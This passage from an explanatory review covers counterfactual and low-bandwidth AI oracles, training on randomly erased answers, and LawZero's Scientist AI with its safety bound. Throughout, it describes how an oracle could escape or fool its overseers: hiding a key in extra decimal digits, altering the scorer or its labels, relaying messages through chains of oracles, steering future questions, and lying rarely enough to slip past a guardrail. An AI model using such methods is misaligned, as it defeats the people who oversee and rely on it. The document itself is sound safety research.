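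The scoring system must also be out of the oracle's reach. In the forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asked how anyone could secure an automatic scorer against a superintelligence. The highest-scoring strategy might be to alter the program that tracks stock prices so that it always agrees with the answer. People couldn't catch this by reading the answer, because the procedure forbids it. Another participant suggested getting the true value before anything else sees the oracle's answer, then comparing the two with a very simple calculation, such as the distance between two numbers. This leaves less to attack, but it helps only if the oracle can't break out of its computer or copy itself before the shutdown, as the derivation assumes.

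The third assumption is that the oracle maximises reward only within the current episode. Armstrong concedes that if this fails entirely, the design offers no safety, because the oracle could leak the key a little at a time over many answers. For an oracle that gives later episodes a very small weight, he suggests allowing fewer digits in the answer. Suppose the honest forecast is 6. An oracle allowed four decimal places can hide a message by writing 6.0417, which adds less than 0.002 to its squared error. If it may write only whole numbers, the smallest change adds 1 to that error.

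Even if all three assumptions hold, they only remove the incentive to write a dangerous answer. In the same discussion, some participants worried that an oracle early in its training might produce a persuasive escape message by accident. Others replied that the chance would be tiny because nothing would push it towards such messages. That reply is convincing for a long, intricate argument, but less so for a short answer that happens to cause harm, such as an honest forecast that starts a panic.

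### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. Their average profits fell by one per company, from 23 for company A to −2 for company Z, and each company's profit varied randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units forecast the profit of a randomly chosen company. After an erasure, the company made its ordinary profit. Otherwise it made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the forecast, as in the example of the company with a strength of 6.

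The network learned only from the erased episodes. Its error on unread answers fell with training, as expected, since an exact network's only error on them would come from random variation in profits. But its error on the answers Alice read never dropped below a certain minimum.

We can estimate that minimum. If a company's ordinary profit is $c$ and the network forecasts exactly $c$, publishing the forecast produces a profit of $0.7c + 0.6c = 1.3c$. The forecast is then too low by $0.3c$, and the squared error is $0.09c^2$. The average of $c^2$ over the 26 companies is 166.5, so the average squared error is about 15. The random part of the profits adds less than half a point. The error depends heavily on the scale of the profits, and would be about 19 if the companies' average profits ran from 25 down to 0. More training cannot reduce it, because the network already correctly forecasts the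 profit when nobody reads the forecast, which is what it is trained to do.

At the start of training, the network did better on read answers than on unread ones, which the formula also explains. An untrained network that forecast zero for every company would be wrong by $c$ if its answer was erased but only by $0.7c$ if the answer was read, because the forecast would lower the profit.

The experiment confirms that the two errors separate as the mathematics predicts. It does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because such a small network had no model of its readers and could not have planned to influence them. It also shows why evaluators should measure a counterfactual oracle's accuracy on the erased answers, since a large error on the others may mean only that people reacted to them.

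### Writing a question the system can score

The automatic system has to determine $F$ without help, so Alice must define it completely in advance. She could enter some of the values herself after an erasure, but Armstrong warns that this would take great discipline, because she would have to judge the outcome dispassionately and without knowing the forecast.

This limit still allows many kinds of question. If $F$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, the best answer is the event's probability. The oracle can also answer many questions at once. If an erasure occurs, its reward is the sum of the separate scores. The design puts no limit on the length of an answer.

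Some questions need a carefully chosen scoring rule. Suppose Alice asks which of three outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is, when the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If she scores the stated probability by its squared error, the expected penalty is 0.24 for naming the first outcome and 0.09 for naming the third. The oracle would therefore name the least likely outcome, because it is the easiest to predict. Armstrong instead uses a rule $S_g$ in which $g$ is increasing. With $g(o) = o^2$, naming an outcome of probability $p$ has an expected score of $p^2$, so the oracle does best by naming the 60% outcome. Erasure stops the oracle from making events easier to predict, but a badly chosen scoring rule can still lead it to answer an easier question than the one Alice asked.

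### What people must do after an erasure

What people do after an erasure determines the answers they get the rest of the time. Suppose a hospital asks what share of its patients would recover on a new drug. If its doctors stick to the old drug whenever they receive no forecast, an erasure produces no recovery rate to compare with the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to be accurate. If the doctors instead give the drug only to their healthiest patients, the oracle will forecast the recovery rate for that group. To get a useful answer, the hospital has to plan a trial with randomly chosen patients and carry it out whenever an erasure occurs.

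Trying the options at random also removes the oracle's incentive to lie in the earlier example of a manager choosing between two projects. Suppose that after an erasure the manager picks a project by coin toss and scores the forecast for it. The expected penalty is about 0.22 if the oracle is honest. Giving the better project a 20% chance of success instead of 50% raises the penalty to 0.26, because the manager now tries that project half the time.

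Alice must also not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If she does, the first oracle's best forecast has to account for her reading the second answer. In the company example, suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being erased and she asks at most one more time. The second oracle forecasts 6. Alice will probably read this, and the profit will then be 7.8. The first oracle's best forecast is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. If she instead keeps asking identical oracles until an answer is not erased, they all have the same best forecast, and she is certain to read it eventually. This brings back the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5 that the design was meant to avoid.

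Armstrong's rule is that Alice should wait to ask again until the matter has resolved and the oracle has received its score. In the discussion *Oracle paper*, one participant proposed that the oracle should also assume that nobody will read any of its future answers, so that repeated questions would do no harm. The reply was that such a situation is extremely unlikely, and that Alice would probably behave strangely in it after losing one answer after another. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the chance of losing five in a row is one in ten billion. Under the proposal, every answer would depend on how a very frustrated person behaves in a situation that almost never arises, so it is better to discourage repeated questions.

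### The 2019 contest

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful to ask an oracle. In his own example, a funder has a million possible AI safety projects to choose from. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year and comparing their work. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others. Usually no erasure occurs, and the funder can use the recommendation.

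According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it predict what people would achieve if they did some difficult piece of work. People do the work only after an erasure, and the automatic system then compares their result with the prediction. If a study costs $1 million and the erasure probability is 1%, the average cost per question is $10,000. The other 99% of the time, users read a prediction of what the study would have found.

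Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle with several ideas of this kind. One was to have the oracle predict the most popular future posts on a research forum, with a machine-learning model measuring how closely the prediction resembled the real posts. This is attractive because readers would see roughly what people were going to write anyway. The oracle might produce text that fools the similarity model, and Dai suggested using a simpler measure if that happened. Another participant asked what would happen if a different AI system had written some of the future posts to manipulate their readers. Dai suggested predicting posts on a private forum instead. Armstrong also awarded 150 dollars in the contest for pointing out the wider problem of later systems passing messages backwards through chains of oracles.

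The answers can be no better than the work they imitate. One participant said that comparing an oracle's essay with an expert's gives only human-level performance. That may still be very useful if the oracle can produce in an hour what would take a team a year.

Other entries did not need people to do the work. Several asked for a proof of a hard theorem, which a proof-checking program could verify after an erasure. Another asked for forecasts on every open question on a prediction website, scored by the points they would have earned there.

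### Answers about a world that usually does not happen

The people who read a counterfactual oracle's answer are never in the situation it describes, which is an advantage for warnings. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose the oracle forecasts 300 deaths in a flood, officials evacuate the valley and nobody dies. The forecast was right about what would have happened if nobody had read it, and the oracle isn't penalized because the actual toll was different. An oracle rewarded for forecasts that come true would score higher if officials ignored the warning, so it would have an incentive to make the warning less convincing.

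However, the officials cannot tell from the forecast of 300 deaths whether the evacuation will work. They could ask about that separately, but only if they commit to evacuating after some randomly chosen erasures, which they may be unwilling to do.

For other questions, the difference between the two worlds is a source of error. An honest forecast can be self-fulfilling by accident, as when a published 20% risk that a bank will fail starts a run on it. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* warned that answers can become arbitrarily wrong once people read them. Another hoped that the accidental effects would be small, because the oracle would not be searching for self-fulfilling answers. This seems reasonable for a forecast that a few engineers read in private, but much less so for a published forecast about a bank or an election.

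The oracle also has a blind spot for disasters that would destroy its scoring system. Suppose an earthquake that would do this has a 10% chance of occurring. The oracle is scored only in the other 90% of cases, when there is no such earthquake, so it scores best by forecasting a probability of zero. One entry in the *Contest* noted that this could give users a false sense of security. Another participant proposed immediately scoring the oracle as though the disaster had happened, and correcting the score later if the system survived. One objection was that this would not work for an oracle trained on past results, because all its data would come from cases in which the system survived. Attacks that might fail are easier to handle. A failed attack leaves a record, so a forecast of one could serve as a warning that a successful attack is possible.

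### Limiting the length of the answer instead

The contest also covered a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list. People read the answer and act on it, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. Armstrong's paper calls this the on-policy oracle because it makes predictions about the world it expects to be in.

In terms of the game with Alice and Eve, the list has to be too short for the oracle to communicate the key. A choice among 1,000 companies conveys just under 10 bits, which is unlikely to be enough for a persuasive argument. But nobody knows what length is safe. Armstrong notes that the oracle could need very little information to escape if the computer is easy to hack, or a lot if it has to convince a group of sceptics.

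Alice chooses the reward to suit her question. If she wants the best-performing share out of a list $L$, and the oracle's choice finishes the year in rank $r$, she can use

$$R = \frac{|L| - r}{|L| - 1}$$

This gives 1 for first place and 0 for last. If she cares mainly about finding the winner, she can use $1/r$, which drops from 1 to 0.5 between first and second place.

People can judge the outcome themselves, which is a major advantage. Alice does not have to define success in advance if the oracle can predict what she will approve of. In one of the two winning entries in this category, by William_S, the oracle receives a plan for building a safe AI system and a list of possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, and researchers spend a fixed time on that line and on another chosen at random. The oracle earns its reward if they find its choice more useful. In the other winning entry,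 by Wei Dai, the oracle suggests where investigators should look for evidence of a serious crime.

The low-bandwidth oracle still has an incentive to make its own answer come true. In Armstrong's second experiment, a network was given 14 of the 26 companies, chosen at random, and had to name the most profitable. In one version, being named raised the profits of half the companies (A, C, E and so on) by 10 and lowered those of the rest by 10. Company B had an average profit of 22 and company C 21, but naming B reduced B's profit to 12 and naming C raised C's to 31, so the network got more reward for naming C. The network was more accurate in the version without this effect, where it had a simpler rule to learn.

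Armstrong advises asking questions whose best answer stays the best after people hear it. The worst questions are those where an unlikely option becomes likely just because the oracle names it. Every option the oracle can choose must also be acceptable, since even a yes-or-no answer is dangerous if the question is whether to release another AI system and Alice would act on a "yes".

Alice can split a question that needs a longer answer into parts, as long as she can check each part before asking the next. Suppose a prize lies behind one of 100 numbered doors. Asking one oracle for the door number's first digit and another for its second is risky, because she can't reward either until she has both digits, and each could pass on half of the key. If the building instead has ten doors, each leading to ten more, and a sign behind the correct first door, she can reward the first answer before she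 asks for the second.

The choice between the two designs depends mostly on the question. The counterfactual oracle is better for long or numerical answers, forecasts that many people will read, and outcomes that a machine can record. The low-bandwidth oracle is better when only people can judge the result, when they are unwilling to follow a random plan after an erasure, or when they need advice that accounts for their reaction to it.

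## Training the oracle on randomly chosen unread answers

The erasure reward determines which answer is best for an oracle that already maximises its reward. A real oracle would probably be a neural network that starts with more or less random answers and has to learn better ones. Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that such a counterfactual oracle is a fairly ordinary machine-learning system, apart from how its designers choose the training examples.

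### From rewards to labels

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that come with correct answers, called labels. If the question is about a company's profit next year, the label is the profit the company goes on to make. The loss is the distance between the system's answer and the label. Gradient descent changes each of the system's parameters slightly, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

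In Dai's version, an erasure event makes the current episode a training episode. Gradient descent updates the oracle once the profit is known, and the oracle learns nothing from the answers that Alice reads. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so the oracle can adjust when the world changes. Dai warns that it might perform very badly until it has adjusted.

The labels must also be independent of the oracle's answers, so whoever produces a label may see the question but not the answer. People who act on predictions and then treat the results as neutral data can draw harmful conclusions. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower pneumonia risk for patients with asthma. These patients had done well because they had received more aggressive care, so a hospital that gave them less care because of the model would have harmed them.

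Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose something close to an erasure for medical risk scores. When doctors treat the patients with high scores, fewer of those patients fall ill, so a model retrained on the results will underestimate their risk. They suggest holding out part of the population, treating that group without guidance from the score, and updating the model only on that group's data.

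### What random selection adds

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described nearly the same procedure under the name "counterfactual oversight". His essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on the reference site Arbital, starts from the usual workflow, in which a team labels some data, trains a system on it and then deploys it. This can go wrong when the world changes and the data become less relevant, or when the data contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. For example, if every company in the training data that had a new factory also happened to have a good year, the system may learn to give new factories too much weight.

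Christiano's remedy is to label a random subset of the cases that come up while the system is in use, and to keep training on those. The draw happens after the system has answered, so any case may turn out to be a training case. If the draw does not depend on the question $q$ or the answer $o$, then

$$P(q, o \mid \text{labelled}) = P(q, o \mid \text{read})$$

The system therefore cannot be careful only in training, unless it can predict the draw. By contrast, a system trained on last year's records could learn to tell old cases from new ones by their dates, and so could be right about every old case and wrong about every new one. Christiano thinks such strict randomisation is overkill for most present systems, but he finds it reassuring that a fairly robust method, needing fairly few resources, exists for extreme cases.

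The equation covers questions and answers but not outcomes, since people still react to the answers they read.

Labelled answers are also a fair test of the oracle, because it gave each one before seeing the label. It can't do well by memorising old answers, as a system can when its developers test it on its training data.

Christiano's related essay *Human in counterfactual loop* applies the idea to systems that act. Suppose a program trades shares and has to judge whether a person would approve of each trade. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. A person reviews the trade only if the coin comes up heads, possibly long after the trade was made. Either way, the program predicts the verdict the person would give after heads, and acts on that prediction. The reviewer can spend hours on a decision the program made in a second, and can cover many machines. If 10,000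 machines each make 100 decisions a day, the reviewer gets ten cases a day.

Random selection alone does not protect the label. Christiano describes the learner as trying to do what an evaluator would rate highly. If the evaluator sees the system's output before rating it, a persuasive one can earn a better rating, as happened in the chatbot experiments of Williams and his co-authors. Rating only 1% of the conversations would leave that incentive in place. Random selection must be combined with Dai's rule that the label comes from someone who has not seen the answer.

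In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that a published answer may also reveal a hidden one, because an oracle's answers to different questions can be logically connected. Suppose the draw hides a forecast of a company's profit, but Alice reads the same oracle's forecast of the company's sales. She can roughly work out the hidden forecast, and her reaction affects the actual profit, which is the training label for that forecast. To prevent this, Alice could make one draw for a group of related questions and hide all the answers or none.

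### Choosing the labelling rate

At a labelling rate of 1%, 10,000 questions yield about 100 labels, and Alice can read the other 9,900 answers. Suppose she checks the labelled answers for serious mistakes and finds none. The table shows the highest true rate of serious mistakes at which the oracle would still have a 5% chance of this result.

| Labelling rate | Labels | Answers read | Mistake rate still plausible |
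|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 26% |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.3% |

So even after 100 clean labels, the answers Alice has read could contain nearly 300 serious mistakes. Hiding answers at a higher rate gives her better evidence and trains the oracle faster, but she loses more answers and has to pay for more labels. In medicine, a patient can miss a useful treatment because an answer was withheld. Some delays don't depend on the rate. If the questions are about annual profits, the first label arrives after a year however many answers she hides.

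Rare disasters are harder to catch. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is catastrophic, with a loss of a million, and all the others are perfect. The average loss is then 1,000, but there is a 90% chance that 100 answers chosen at random for labelling include no catastrophe and show an average loss of zero. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a research rule never to conclude that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. Christiano's claim that good behaviour on the training data carries over to use therefore holds for typical behaviour but gives much less assurance about the worst case.

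The best rate depends on how many questions people ask. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a holdout set, the total cost for a population of size $N$ can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$, so that a population eight times larger costs only about four times as much. A simple model gives the same exponent. Suppose each hidden answer costs 1 unit, and that training on $n$ labels leaves errors that cost $1/\sqrt{n}$ per question. The total is

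$$n + \frac{N}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is lowest at $n = (N/2)^{2/3}$. For 10,000 questions this means 292 labels, a rate of 2.9%, and a total cost of 877. A rate of 1% would cost 1,100 and a rate of 10% about 1,316. For 80,000 questions the best rate falls to 1.5%. The costs here are invented, but a heavily used oracle can generally afford to hide a smaller share of its answers.

Christiano argues that the rate of human review should not fall to zero, because people who never review a case forget how to do it, and a weak system needs regular examples of their judgements to predict them. He thinks a more advanced system could need very few examples. If it heard someone ask for care with some boxes, for instance, it could infer that the person would object to dropping them.

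### Trazzi's criticism

Michaël Trazzi argued that the original design assumes an oracle that answers optimally from the start, and that getting such an oracle is the hard part. An oracle that had to learn from its rewards would get zero in the 99% of episodes without an erasure, whatever it answered. Suppose one answer has an expected score of −1 after an erasure and another has −4. Over all episodes, their average rewards are −0.01 and −0.04. In any one episode, whether an erasure occurs affects the reward far more than this difference of 0.03. Trazzi worried that the zeros might prevent the oracle from ever learning.

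The fix suggested in reply was to skip the update when people read the answer, as Dai's version does. Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. According to Trazzi, Armstrong thought the zeros would at worst slow down learning.

Trazzi also pointed out that an untrained oracle would be dangerous to consult. At a 1% erasure rate, people would read an average of 99 answers before the first erasure, all from a system that had learned nothing. An obvious solution is to train the oracle in isolation first and then deploy it with its parameters more or less fixed, but Trazzi thought this was no different from ordinary practice. Others suggested doing both, with enough initial training to make the oracle useful and occasional erasures afterwards to keep it up to date. They conceded that this combination might not be original either, but they considered it new that nobody sees an answer from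 a learning episode until the episode is over. I think that's a fair description of the contribution.

### A version for sequence predictors

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward function at all, or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong found that it would. The predictor receives a series of observations and makes a prediction $p_n$ of the next one, $o_n$. Its history $h_{n-1}$ contains all earlier observations and predictions, along with a special symbol $e$ wherever an erasure occurred. The predictor always gives its best prediction for the history with another $e$ at the end, as though the current answer were certain to be erased. If nothing leaks, then for any two predictions $p_n$ and $p'_n$

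$$P(o_n \mid h_{n-1}, e, p_n) = P(o_n \mid h_{n-1}, e, p'_n)$$

Without the symbol, the predictor would look for a self-fulfilling prediction, and its users could not easily tell which one it would find.

Alice can also use the symbol to measure the oracle's influence. For the company with an underlying strength of 6, the prediction with the symbol is 6. If Alice publishes that figure, the profit will be 7.8. A second prediction, made without the symbol, can estimate this. The difference of 1.8 is the effect of publishing. But the second prediction has to stay private, because publishing 7.8 would change the profit again.

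This version can also learn from read answers, since they are part of its history. That helps when erasures are rare, but a predictor that has seen 100 erasures and 9,900 read answers may fail to learn what the symbol means. If it then treats all the cases alike, it will forecast close to 7.8 instead of 6, and the oracle will begin to drift towards the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5.

### Would training teach the oracle to corrupt its labels?

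Dai first claimed that supervised training rules out both self-fulfilling predictions and tampering if a simple and secure program compares the answer with the label. In the comments on Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the label is a physical record, which the oracle might be able to change. Turner added that making the label hard to change would still leave people running a system that looks for ways to harm them.

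Christiano replied that gradient descent does not optimise for this behaviour, and a short calculation shows why. If the forecast is $x$ and the profit is $y$, the loss changes with the forecast at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}(x-y)^2 = 2(x-y)\left(1 - \frac{dy}{dx}\right)$$

The term $dy/dx$ measures how much the forecast influences the profit. Training software reads $y$ from a file as a fixed number, so it leaves this term out and uses only $2(x-y)$. Each update therefore moves the answer towards the label and leaves the label unchanged.

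In the example of the company with speculators, a search that took the forecast's influence into account would settle on 8.4, the false forecast that keeps profits predictable. Gradient descent on answers that people read removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it would settle on 10.5, which is accurate but self-fulfilling. Hiding the answers during training removes the self-fulfilling forecast too, and gradient descent then settles on the company's ordinary profit of 6.

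Some reinforcement learning methods lack this protection. If the oracle once gets a perfect score by corrupting a label, a method that raises the probability of whatever earned a high reward will make the oracle more likely to corrupt labels again.

Christiano's reply leaves open what happens inside a trained oracle. Training might produce a learned optimiser, a network that searches for answers that do well by some internal goal. Ensuring that this goal matches the training goal is the problem of inner alignment. Dai described two such networks, one that minimises the true distance between answer and label and another that minimises the number the grading program outputs. They behave identically in every episode without tampering, so nobody can tell them apart by their answers. If the second network corrupted the grader, it would get a loss of zero, and gradient descent would leave it unchanged.

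Dai then realised that even the first network might reduce the true distance by changing the label. People need an oracle that minimises the true loss while treating the label as something it can't affect, even if it can. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent, doubted that training would easily produce one, and added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind.

A label can also mislead even if the oracle doesn't tamper with it. Dai's post describes a hostile group or AI system that takes control of the labels in the future. An oracle that foresees this would minimize its loss by predicting the labels the hostile party will enter, and that party could choose labels so that the oracle's predictions of them help it now. Hiding answers doesn't prevent this, because the influence comes from outside the oracle.

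### Later episodes and the choice of algorithm

An oracle could also give up some accuracy now to make its later questions easier. Rubi and Johannes describe two goals that would fit the training data but lead to this. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimised its total error would do best if people stopped asking. Either could distort its answers to bring this about, even if each answer is supposed to be about a world in which nobody reads it.

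A commenter called Ofer suggested that training itself might favour such oracles. In his example, the algorithm keeps the model after each episode if it succeeded and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it failed. Although each check concerns only one episode, this can favour a model that manipulates its future questions. Suppose such a model succeeds 99.9% of the time, while an honest one succeeds 90% of the time. The manipulative model will last 1,000 episodes on average and the honest one 10. Even if the random draws produce ten honest models for every manipulative one, a manipulative model will be in place about 91% of the time.

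Dai replied that gradient descent works differently because it follows the loss of the current episode, so it moves away from parameters that make the current answer worse in exchange for better results later. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still held for evolutionary algorithms, which select whole models by their past performance. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms converge, at least roughly, to optimising performance within an episode. He knew of no mechanical test for this, and suggested asking, for any algorithm, whether a policy that helps its own future episodes would be more likely to survive.

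Plain gradient learners also passed in the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Krueger and colleagues, while population-based training often failed. In a further test, the researchers replaced the copying of successful learners with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over a set number of steps. The learner cooperated only when that number was greater than one.

Evan Hubinger, another researcher in the thread, thought that gradient descent might still produce an oracle that cares about later episodes, because such goals are more natural. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value later steps within an episode, and it might well keep valuing later steps after the episode ends, since the boundary between episodes exists only in the training code. Dai answered that an oracle gives one answer per episode, so it has no later steps to learn from. He also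 expected gradient descent to reduce any concern for later episodes, because that concern makes the current answers worse.

Random selection strengthens Dai's argument. An oracle trained only on old records can't influence its later questions, so a hidden interest in doing so doesn't raise its training loss, and gradient descent doesn't correct it. When training instead uses randomly chosen answers during deployment, an oracle that added 0.5 to every forecast to steer later questions would also do so in the hidden cases, since it can't tell which they are. If its forecasts were otherwise exact, each labelled forecast would have a squared error of 0.25, and training would push the forecasts back. This works only for fairly common distortions. If the oracle distorted one answer in a million, labelling 1% of answers would catch about one case per 100 million questions.

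### Answers the oracle could work out for itself

A very capable model might deduce from general knowledge that some answers make themselves come true, even if such cases were kept out of its training data. In one scenario from a forum discussion, people ask an oracle to continue a text. The oracle considers that a hostile AI may have taken over the world and filled it with continuations that turn any oracle that produces them into that AI. It concludes that these are now the most common continuations, produces one, and so makes the prediction true. Another participant found this far-fetched and thought that careful training on unread answers was enough.

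The scenario is speculative, but the general objection is sound, because an oracle trained on unread answers can still know that people will read its answers. Rubi and Johannes distinguish an oracle that doesn't know this from one that knows it but has the goal of predicting the hidden case, which is the kind that erasures train. They think the first kind would be safer, but it is much harder to build, since a model might infer its own existence even from the simple fact that machines can make predictions.

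Rubi and Johannes do give one reason for optimism, which is that training may favour an oracle that reports its honest estimates because it is simpler than one that maximises its score. Both have to work out the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also calculate which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule the two give identical answers throughout training, so the extra calculation is wasted. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what networks tend to learn, and Rubi and Johannes offer no experiment to support it.

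People may weaken the procedure by exempting urgent questions from the draw. A government that needs a flood forecast tonight will not want a 1% chance that the answer stays hidden. But an oracle that can recognise urgent questions could then predict that people will read its answers to them, and no label would ever correct those answers. The government could instead keep urgent questions in the draw and have a conventional forecast ready in case the oracle's answer stays hidden.

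## Predictors trained without feedback from their own answers

For each training label that an oracle with erasure events gains, its readers lose an answer. Developers can avoid this loss and still keep the oracle's influence out of its training data by using only records that already exist and never adding data affected by its answers. This alone does not determine how the oracle will behave once it has readers, because an oracle that steers events can fit the old records as well as one that doesn't. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has tried to solve this problem with a design called Scientist AI.

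### From an imaginary world back to the real one

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. The system would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how much harm another AI's action would do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested that it could predict events in a simulated world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything else.

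Asking an oracle about a world without it is awkward. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would still want forecasts, so they would have a reason to build another oracle. A world where nobody can build one is so different from ours that forecasts about it would often be useless. It also supplies no training data, whereas erasure events can supply some because they occasionally happen.

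LawZero's later work uses questions about the real world instead. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes training the system on questions of the form "How likely would the event be if you were to give the answer $q$?" for different values of $q$. For the company with an underlying strength of 6, the correct replies are a profit of 7.8 if the system publishes 6, 9 if it publishes 8, and 10.5 if it publishes 10.5. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 6 without evaluating any of these cases.

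Only one forecast ever gets published, so a real outcome is available as a label for only one value of $q$. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. The LawZero group has suggested setting up small artificial situations in which a forecast changes the outcome, and including the results in the training data. The system would then have to generalise from these to real cases involving banks and elections.

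### What the training may depend on

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define consequence-invariant training as a process "whose objective and updates are functions of the fixed dataset and prior alone". The prior $P_0$ is a probability distribution over causal models of the world before the system has seen any data, and might favour models with short descriptions. The dataset $D_n$ contains $n$ records. Together they determine the correct answer to every question, which is the Bayesian posterior:

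$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The training objective $J$ measures how far the predictor $Q$ is from this posterior, and it is zero only when $Q$ gives the posterior probability for every question.

The definition excludes any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network. Developers therefore can't reward the predictor for later events or keep whichever version had the lowest error after deployment. They also can't add the observed effects of its answers to the dataset during the same run, though they may include them as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run. A company that chose its next predictor by customer ratings would break the rule, because that selection is the kind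 of outer loop that revealed hidden incentives in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

The objective can still include future events as things to predict. The predictor may lose points for a forecast that differs from $P_n$, but not for causing an outcome that somebody dislikes.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities as they were, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers every question as $Q$ would answer the rearranged one. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

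$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q) \quad\text{and}\quad T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q')$$

where $T(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$. In other words, if two futures are alike as far as the prior is concerned, swapping them must not affect the scoring or the updates. An objective with a bonus for bringing about one of the two would fail, because the swap would move the bonus to a different predictor.

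Their example is a point that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could guide the point to +5 without ever being wrong. That would require pushing right at both −3 and +3. A predictor with the mirror symmetry can't do this, because it must push left at −3 if it pushes right at +3. It could still guide the point to 0, because pushing towards the centre from both sides is symmetrical. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal property is hard to test from outside, and they have not worked out exactly how it relates to the plain ban on feedback.

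A language model already satisfies most of the plain ban on feedback from its own answers in its first phase of training, when it learns to predict the next word of a fixed collection of text. But people with goals wrote the text, and a model that imitates them may pick up their goals. Scientist AI therefore needs a step called contextualization, which attributes each claim to its source. For example, the dataset records that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards, and the predictor separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. Only measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs enter the dataset as facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not yet have a complete algorithm for it.

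### The safety bound

A partly trained predictor will differ from the posterior, and some of the differences could be dangerous. The design therefore adds a guardrail of ordinary, auditable code, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the code withholds it.

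A predictor that underestimates harm could defeat this check. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers together raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a harm with probability $p$ are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.

Their main theorem sorts predictors into bands with similar values of $J$. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If $\nu_t$ stands for probabilities after $t$ training steps, then for every $t$

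$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

If, in every band, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, then the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

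The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and wrongly approves 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

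This calculation, which treats the errors as independent, is offered only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. It is also the weakest part of the argument, because a network that had learned to underrate slow psychological harm would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The share of such networks might be much closer to 1% than to $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues accept that the estimate can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little effect on the loss.

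The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on consequence-invariance. Training never receives a signal that points towards the dangerous predictors, so it can favour them only by accident. The objective also penalizes false risk estimates, so coordinated deception raises the loss. Suppose safety questions make up 5% of the training weight, $J$ is the average squared distance from the posterior, and a predictor answers 1% when the true posterior risk is 30%. Doing this on every safety question would raise its loss by 0.05 × 0.29², or about 0.0042. Doing it on one safety question in 10,000 would raise the loss by about 0.0000004, which is too small to have much effect on training. The penalty therefore discourages widespread deception, but not a lie that the predictor needs to tell only once.

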